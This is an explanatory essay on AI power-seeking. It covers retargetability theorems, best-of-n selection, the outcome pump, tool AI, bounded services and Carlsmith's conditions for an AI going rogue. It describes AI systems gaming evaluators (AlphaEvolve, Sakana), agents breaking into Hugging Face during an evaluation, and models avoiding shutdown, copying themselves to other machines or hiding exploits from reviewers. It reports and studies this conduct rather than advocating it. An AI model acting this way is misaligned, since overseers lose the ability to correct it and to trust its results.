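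Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which turns a reward function into a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions), and power-seeking as a property of that policy. A policy seeks power if its actions lead to situations from which it could do well under a wide range of reward functions.

In a best-of-n system, the setting is the scorer, which engineers can replace without changing the model. The loop is then the retargetable part, and the plan it returns is what may gain power. If many different scorers led the system to return plans that gain power, that wouldn't show that the model wants power, since random draws can have the same tendency.

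### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

The theorem's random draws are of outcomes, which is very different from acting at random. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except going down is fatal. If a procedure assigns a value to each action and picks the highest, at least four times as many settings of those values favor a fatal action as favor going down. If it instead assigns values to outcomes and knows how to reach them, most settings favor going down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

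The gap can be several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are 1,000 destinations across a bridge and one on this side, and crossing takes ten correct moves in a row, with five options for each move. Someone who picks a destination at random and can drive there will cross the bridge more than 99.9% of the time. Ten random moves lead across only about once in ten million attempts. Using a loop to draw 1,000 such sequences and keep the best one raises the chance to only about one in 10,000.

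A system can select outcomes only if some part of it can bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a learning method from 2015, couldn't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward function could retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later method that can find distant rooms and remember how to return to them, is probably much easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable methods to be more retargetable in general.

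One reason given in 2022 for considering it safe to train an agent on a task was that agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to avoid being switched off. That is less reassuring for models that work on a problem for hours, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Erdős problems.

### Testing the conditions on best-of-n

In a typical best-of-n system, the language model supplies the knowledge of how to reach an outcome. But it proposes some kinds of plan very often and others almost never, regardless of how many different plans of each kind are possible.

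Suppose one in a million of a coding model's proposals involves gaining power, for example by copying an administrator's password to get around a restriction. Best-of-n can make any kind of output at most n times as likely, so with 1,000 samples the system returns such a proposal at most 0.1% of the time, even if the scorer gives these proposals its highest score. If the scorer ignores the password and rates only the code, the rate may stay at one in a million.

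The theorem's condition fails here because rearranging the scores can't redirect the system in the sense it requires. With 1,000 samples, no scorer can make the system more likely to gain power than not. That would take at least 693,000 samples. Possible plans that gain power may far outnumber those that don't, but this makes no difference if the model hardly ever writes plans that gain power.

This is less reassuring for a system that people use often. Over a million runs, a rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 plans that gain power, compared with one if each run returned a single unselected sample. The starting rate can also be much higher. If one proposal in 100 gains power, a set of 1,000 samples will almost certainly include one, and whether the system returns it depends on the scorer. The starting rate depends on the model, its tools and the task in the prompt, so researchers would have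 to measure it separately for each system.

### Repeated rounds and further training

Cumulative selection can raise the limit because the factor of n applies again in each round. Suppose gaining power takes two steps, finding a password and then using it, and the model proposes each with probability 1 in 1,000. One proposal in a million then contains both steps, so a single round of 2,000 samples finds them together at most 0.2% of the time.

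If each step raises the score, the second round can start from a draft containing the password, and two rounds of 1,000 samples will find both steps about 40% of the time.

Training can have a larger effect than selection alone because it changes what the model proposes. Suppose the scorer always ranks plans that gain power highest, and engineers train the model to imitate the plans that best-of-1,000 returns. If the imitation is perfect, the share of the model's proposals that gain power rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. Running best-of-1,000 with the new model then returns such a plan 63% of the time, and a second round of training could raise the model's own rate to 63%. With a scorer that reliably rejects these plans, the same procedure would make them rarer.

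Real training may rarely sample an unlikely plan. With GRPO and eight answers per problem, a plan with a one-in-a-million probability would come up about once in 125,000 problems. But training can make a plan more likely without ever sampling it. A model that learns to get around obstacles in ordinary tasks might treat a password prompt as one more obstacle.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another way training could reinforce power-seeking. A highly capable model with harmful goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalize bad behavior. It would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the harmful goals that led it to behave well. This explains how such goals could survive training, but not why they would arise, since a model with harmless goals would earn the same rewards. The paper argues separately that harmful goals are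 likely to develop.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to a model that learns a goal in training. They assume that the model is equally likely to learn any goal that would have earned the same rewards in training. These goals can differ on situations that never came up. For any goal that favors shutting down in a new situation, we can swap some values to get other goals that don't, without changing the training rewards. Most of these goals therefore lead the model to avoid shutdown.

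This result no longer requires the model to be optimal, but it does require it to have a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that this replaces one idealization with another. It also notes that it is still unknown whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

### Why a useful means may go unused

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that we can infer from this what agents will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI could be catastrophic, one would have to establish the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

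A best-of-n system can similarly fail to pursue a useful plan. Even if the scorer rates a plan to steal a password above every alternative, the system will return such a plan at most 0.1% of the time when the model rarely proposes one. In Thorstad's example, by contrast, the person can easily think of robbing a bank but has other values that rule it out.

One reply is that there is no gap, because a complete utility function already includes those values, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will gain power if that is best overall. But this applies only to agents that maximize expected utility, and coherence arguments don't establish that a model inside a loop does so. The reply also leaves open how many AI systems will have values that favor restraint.

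Thorstad's main objections to the theorems concern that last question. He focuses on the 2021 version but expects many of his points to apply to later versions. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these options at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values make some crime the best choice. This doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a count of rearranged reward functions doesn't show what a well-trained AI system is likely to value.

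He also objects that the count depends on how we describe the options. The theorem treats shutdown as a single state that an agent can never leave. Suppose we replace it with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. So either building a Dreamland would solve the problem, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

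His remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense. The objection seems right as a criticism of the theorem, since Pac-Man can survive without taking anything from anyone.

### Replies to Thorstad

Turner and Tadepalli's later examples suggest an answer to Thorstad's Dreamland example. When they analyze learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they let the reward depend only on which items the player holds. If the reward in Thorstad's example depended only on a feature that was the same in every Dreamland state, all of Dreamland would count as one outcome, and making it larger wouldn't attract more agents. But someone still has to choose the features, and if the reward depended on the number of sheep, Dreamland would again count as many outcomes. The result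 depends on this choice, much as a measurement of optimization in bits depends on the choice of baseline.

The objection about swapped values is harder to answer. Some variation in what models learn is realistic, because developers train models with different reward functions and make mistakes. But they don't choose reward functions by shuffling values at random. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection by considering only goals that fit the training. They still assume that those goals are equally likely, while Thorstad would expect a capable model trained on varied data to learn some of them much more readily than others.

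He points out that language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is only weak evidence about behavior, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without relying on rewards or a particular kind of environment. He asks what an expected-utility maximizer would do if we knew nothing about its final goals, so that any assignment of values to outcomes was as likely as any rearrangement of those values. Power, under several definitions of the term, is then useful for most goals.

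However, Tarsney also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. A seat in parliament and a well-equipped laboratory each make some things possible that the other doesn't, so neither clearly gives an agent more power. In such cases, instrumental convergence doesn't predict which one an agent would choose. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve almost any goal.

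His argument therefore applies best to systems far more powerful than a model that samples code for a test suite. It also assumes we know nothing about a system's goals, which is reasonable if we know nothing about how the system was made. But we usually know something about an AI system's training data, prompt and scorer, and that can make some goals much more likely than others.

### Turner's later doubts

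Turner has become a critic of this kind of argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking. He now considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the model it trains. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the model's parameters. A model may learn to do things that earned reward in training without learning to seek reward. The 2022 paper had already mentioned this concern in a footnote.

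He also borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how counting can mislead. Suppose we train a neural network on a sample of four-digit addition problems. Nearly all functions that fit the sample give wrong answers on other problems, so counting functions suggests that the network will fail on them too. In practice, such networks learn to add. Training strongly favors some functions over others, which the count ignores.

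These doubts don't invalidate the theorem. Its condition concerns how a change in the reward changes a trained model's behavior, so it can hold even if the model doesn't have reward as its goal. But if a language model's behavior comes largely from its pretraining text, rearranging the reward in a later stage may not redirect that behavior. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing their behavior.

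Turner still worries about people turning models into agents with scaffolding and giving them large projects. A commenter asked him about training powerful models for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because it might well produce agents with broad aims, though he didn't think it would necessarily end in disaster.

In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, critics cited AlphaZero as a counterexample because its tree search looks for moves that lead to a win. Turner replied that he would call reward the system's main target if most of its optimization power came from searching on the reward signal itself. He didn't think this was true of AlphaZero, whose search relies on a trained network to evaluate positions. A critic answered that a long enough search would correct the network's errors and end up following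 the true result of the game.

Both descriptions can fit the same program at different points in a game. Near the end, the search can reach finished games and use their actual results, but in the opening it depends mostly on the network's estimates.

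## Whether dangerous optimization needs an agent

Some writers on AI risk argue that a system good enough at finding whatever scores highest can do great harm even if no part of it has a goal. Similarly, AlphaZero's opponent loses whether the program is pursuing a real win or its network's estimate of one. Other writers think the worst dangers arise only when a system plans to gain power, and that many useful systems never will.

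### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a hypothetical device called the outcome pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time until events satisfy a condition the user sets. If the condition is that a coin lands heads, the user sees heads on the only toss she remembers. The device can also make some outcomes more likely than others. If it resets time with 99% probability after heads and 1% after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

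In the essay, a man in a wheelchair has such a pump, and his mother is in a burning building. He sets the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button and resets nearly every future in which someone presses it. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. Forbidding explosions wouldn't have helped, because his mother would then have fallen from a second-story window and broken her neck.

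A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The pump excludes only what its user excludes, and the user can't list every terrible way to satisfy his request. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality. In a 2024 note, he explains that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, not whether an AI could understand it.

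The pump has no goals, plans or memory. It works like repeated sampling, with the physical world as the generator and the user's condition as the evaluator, so its results depend on what was likely to happen anyway. Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out in one future in 100, and an explosion would throw her out in one in 100,000. If the pump requires only that she end up outside, a rescue is 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. But if it scores futures by how far away she ends up, it might be a million times as likely to keep a future with an explosion as one with a rescue, which would make the explosion 1,000 times as likely as the rescue. Yudkowsky's conclusion is convincing for selection this strong, but much less so for a pump with a simple condition.

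A language model is also a safer generator than physics in one respect, because it learned from text written by people, who rarely suggest rescuing someone with an explosion. A short best-of-n search keeps much of this protection, but many rounds of cumulative selection, or training on the selected plans, could remove it.

### Tools that search for plans

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI systems as tools instead of agents. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes his example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only describes it.

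Bostrom doubted that this would be enough for very capable systems. According to SuperSummary, a study guide, he argued that a tool's internal search could find dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behavior. Someone would have to carry out a dangerous solution before it did harm, but an agent-like search could do harm while still running. However, Bostrom also suggests in *Superintelligence* that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a system more predictable and transparent.

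A user can reject a dangerous plan only if the tool describes it accurately. *Tools versus agents* (2012) considers a tool that ranks plans by whether people in the future would agree that its summaries were good. Depending on how the tool defines agreement, its top plan could be to kill all humans, with the summary "cure all humans".

The reading guide suggests a way to avoid much of this problem. A tool that searches for the text most likely to make its user produce paperclips will favor persuasive text. A tool could instead search for plans and score each one as if the user were going to carry it out. The chance that he would refuse a plan then doesn't lower its score, so an awful plan can outrank a milder one that he would accept. This tool may recommend something terrible, but disguising the plan wouldn't raise its score. The user could still overlook a danger that the plan doesn't spell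 out.

### A model without goals that writes a loop

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) makes a similar argument about language models. In its story, a model that predicts text has no wants, no memory between calls and no sense of itself. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it gives him a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

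The model only has to infer that a program can call a language model, and that trying many ideas might yield more paperclips than trying one, to write this script. It needs no hidden motive. The user reads the script and decides not to run it.

The essay then imagines what might have happened if he had. One copy of the model notices that the copies aren't coordinating and suggests telling later ones how much time is left. To do that, another copy has to rewrite the script. The new version spawns further versions, which spread to other computers. Eventually one branch starts storing results in a database, becomes better organized than the rest, and shuts them down. The model is no smarter than before. In the essay's words, the system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling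 a different model.

The story plausibly explains how a search could start without anyone intending it, but the later steps are speculative. Even by the essay's own account, the generated code might crash. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of copies may not correct a bad idea.

The essay concedes that the lack of a goal also makes some difference. The user can easily decline to run the script, but an agent that wanted him to run it would try to change his mind. That safeguard has weakened since 2022, because many harnesses now run a model's code without asking anyone. Claude Opus 5 played ARC-AGI-3 in such a harness.

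One objection is that agency and optimization power aren't independent. To keep getting good results in a changing world, a system has to remember what it has tried, predict what will work and correct its course, and these abilities are much of what people mean by agency. The story fits this objection, since the programs waste much of their effort on duplicates until one branch keeps records and coordinates the others. The essay accepts that such a system would probably become an agent if it were smart enough to threaten humanity. It makes a good case that the model doesn't have to be the agent, but gives little reason to think a system could be that dangerous without becoming one.

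### Programs that fool their scorers

Smaller failures clearly don't require an agent. AlphaEvolve's loop behaved like the outcome pump when it kept irregular functions that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration.

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company that later released ShinkaEvolve, announced an evolutionary system that seemed to make code for graphics processors run many times faster. After users who tried the code questioned the results, the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

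In both cases, the loop would have kept the programs whether the model had stumbled on the flaw or recognized it. To find out which happened, engineers could describe the flaw in the prompt and ask the model not to use it. If the exploits continue at the same rate, they are probably accidents. If they stop, the model can at least recognize them, though it may not have done so before.

An agent may also investigate its scorer deliberately. During one evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. AlphaEvolve's loop, by contrast, finds a flaw in its scorer only when a program happens to score well by exploiting it.

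### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each performing some kind of task, rather than the single mind pursuing a utility function that is commonly pictured. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can be far better than people at its task without having any aim beyond it. Companies could still sell agents, but Drexler regards them as one class of product and not, in the words of *Comprehensive AI Services*, as "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

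According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler accepts that a general-purpose AI agent could improve itself, expects that someone will eventually build one, and agrees that this could go very badly. He hopes that by then people will have many highly capable services to help protect them. Looking back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model fit reality quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

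Limits on time and money restrict what a search can do. Epoch AI's limits for each Erdős problem, for example, would also restrict a search that went wrong. But the script in the paperclip story has no overall limit, even though it consists entirely of short, bounded calls to a model, each of which could count as one of Drexler's services.

Safety in Drexler's model therefore depends on what connects the services. If a person reads each result and decides what to request next, she can stop a bad plan between steps. The reading guide to Bostrom points out that people may be slow and scarce compared with AI, which creates pressure to automate those decisions. A program that chooses each service by how much that service would advance some larger aim is close to an agent, even if every service it calls is narrow.

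### What an AI needs before it would seek power

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists what has to be true of an AI before the usual worry about power-seeking applies. He calls it "going rogue" when an AI seeks power in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend. His conditions concerning agency and motivation are:

- The AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
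- Its behavior in the case at hand actually results from such planning.
- It sticks to a plan long enough to complete it.
- The plans it considers include going rogue.
- It cares at least somewhat about outcomes in the world.
- It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers.

The condition about behavior distinguishes having an ability from using it. For example, a language model may write a decent business plan when asked, without choosing its own words by predicting their effects.

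Carlsmith says his discussion also applies to an agent made of separate parts. A model, a scorer and a harness could therefore meet the conditions together even if none does alone. A best-of-n system that returns one tested program usually won't meet them. Its scorer only counts passed tests, so nothing that happens later affects the score, and its model may almost never generate a way to gain power.

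Relying on the model not to propose such plans is risky. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that would reject a rogue plan from one that would choose it but hasn't thought of it. A best-of-n system whose scorer ranked such plans highest would be the second kind of AI, and it would be safe only as long as its model rarely proposed them.

Even an AI that meets all these conditions needs enough incentive. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

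Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she values keeping her job at 0, the money at 10, getting caught at −20, and the lying and stealing themselves at −4, whether or not she is caught. If her chance of success is 50%, the theft is worth 5 − 10 − 4 = −9 to her, so she stays honest. If it rises to 95%, the theft is worth 9.5 − 1 − 4 = 4.5, so she steals. If she valued the lying and stealing at −9 instead, the theft would be worth −0.5 even at 95%, and she would stay honest.

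The company can therefore protect itself by making theft harder or by hiring people who object more strongly to stealing. Carlsmith calls the equivalents for AI option control and motivation control, and thinks people working on AI safety have focused too much on extreme versions of each. His framework is less reassuring for a system that could take over easily and in many ways. The risk of failure would do little to deter such a system, and it could probably find a route that its values allowed.

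He believes current AI agents already meet several of the conditions, at least weakly, because companies want assistants that can plan and carry out long tasks. He is much less sure that the agents' incentives will favor going rogue.

The outcome pump meets almost none of these conditions, and it still kills the mother. The two sides partly describe different dangers. A search can do harm simply because its measure of success leaves something out, whichever part does the optimizing. A system can resist people who try to correct it only if it also predicts what they will do and plans around them.

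### A loop compared with a model that has its own goal

A harmful result alone may not reveal which kind of system produced it. The two differ in how they respond to people's attempts to deal with the problem:

| | Outer loop without an agent | Model with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| When the loop stops | The search ends | The goal remains in the model |
| When the evaluator changes | The next search follows the new evaluator | The model may keep pursuing its old goal |
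| Concealment | Only if selection happens to favor it | Likely when the model expects people to interfere |
| Repair | A better evaluator or weaker selection | Retraining, with limits on what the model can do |

Stopping a script that samples programs ends the search, though any flawed programs it has already delivered may stay in use. Stopping a harness also stops the model inside it, because a model computes only when a program runs it. But if training has given the model a goal, the model can pursue it again when another harness runs it. A model that plans ahead also has a reason to prevent the stop, for example by copying itself to another computer. The paperclip script is harder to classify because it has no goal at first, but anyone who wants to stop it may have to find every script it has started.

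Suppose engineers have been scoring programs by speed and now score them by memory use. The loop is easy to retarget, so its next search will favor programs that use little memory, though an evolutionary loop has to rescore its archive first. A model that had speed as its own goal would still try to make programs fast. But a model might also keep writing fast programs out of habit. The engineers could test for this by blocking the usual ways of making a program fast. A model with the goal would look for new ways, while one acting from habit probably wouldn't.

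Selection can produce concealment without any intent to deceive. Suppose 10% of exploits are hidden in obscure code, and a reviewer catches only 10% of those but 90% of the obvious ones. Out of 1,000 exploits, 90 obvious ones and 90 obscure ones get past her, so the obscure share rises from 10% to 50%. If the next round starts from these programs and new exploits resemble their parents, the share rises to 90% after she reviews again. Her review has become part of the evaluation, and the search adapts to what she misses. A loop that scores only the program's output does not favor obscure code in this way.

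A model with its own goal would conceal more selectively, because it can adjust to who is watching. Researchers could compare how it behaves when it seems to be observed and when it doesn't. A loop that has selected for obscure code should produce about as much of it in both cases, unless the model or its programs can detect the difference.

How to fix a loop depends on how exactly people can specify success. Calculating the integrals exactly would have removed the false scores that AlphaEvolve's irregular functions received. When a task depends on human judgment, fixing one flaw may only lead the search to the next, as when the man forbade explosions and his mother fell from the window. In such cases, it helps to sample fewer candidates and to keep a separate check that isn't used for selection, so that the search can't adapt to the check's mistakes.

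These measures wouldn't remove a goal from a model. Developers would have to retrain it, and if they penalized only the bad behavior they noticed, the model might learn to hide the rest. Carlsmith's combination of motivation control and option control suits this case better, because option control limits what the model can do, which still helps if retraining fails. Some of these limits also work for loops. A harness without network access can't copy a model to another company's computers, whether the plan came from the model's own goal or from a thousand random samples.
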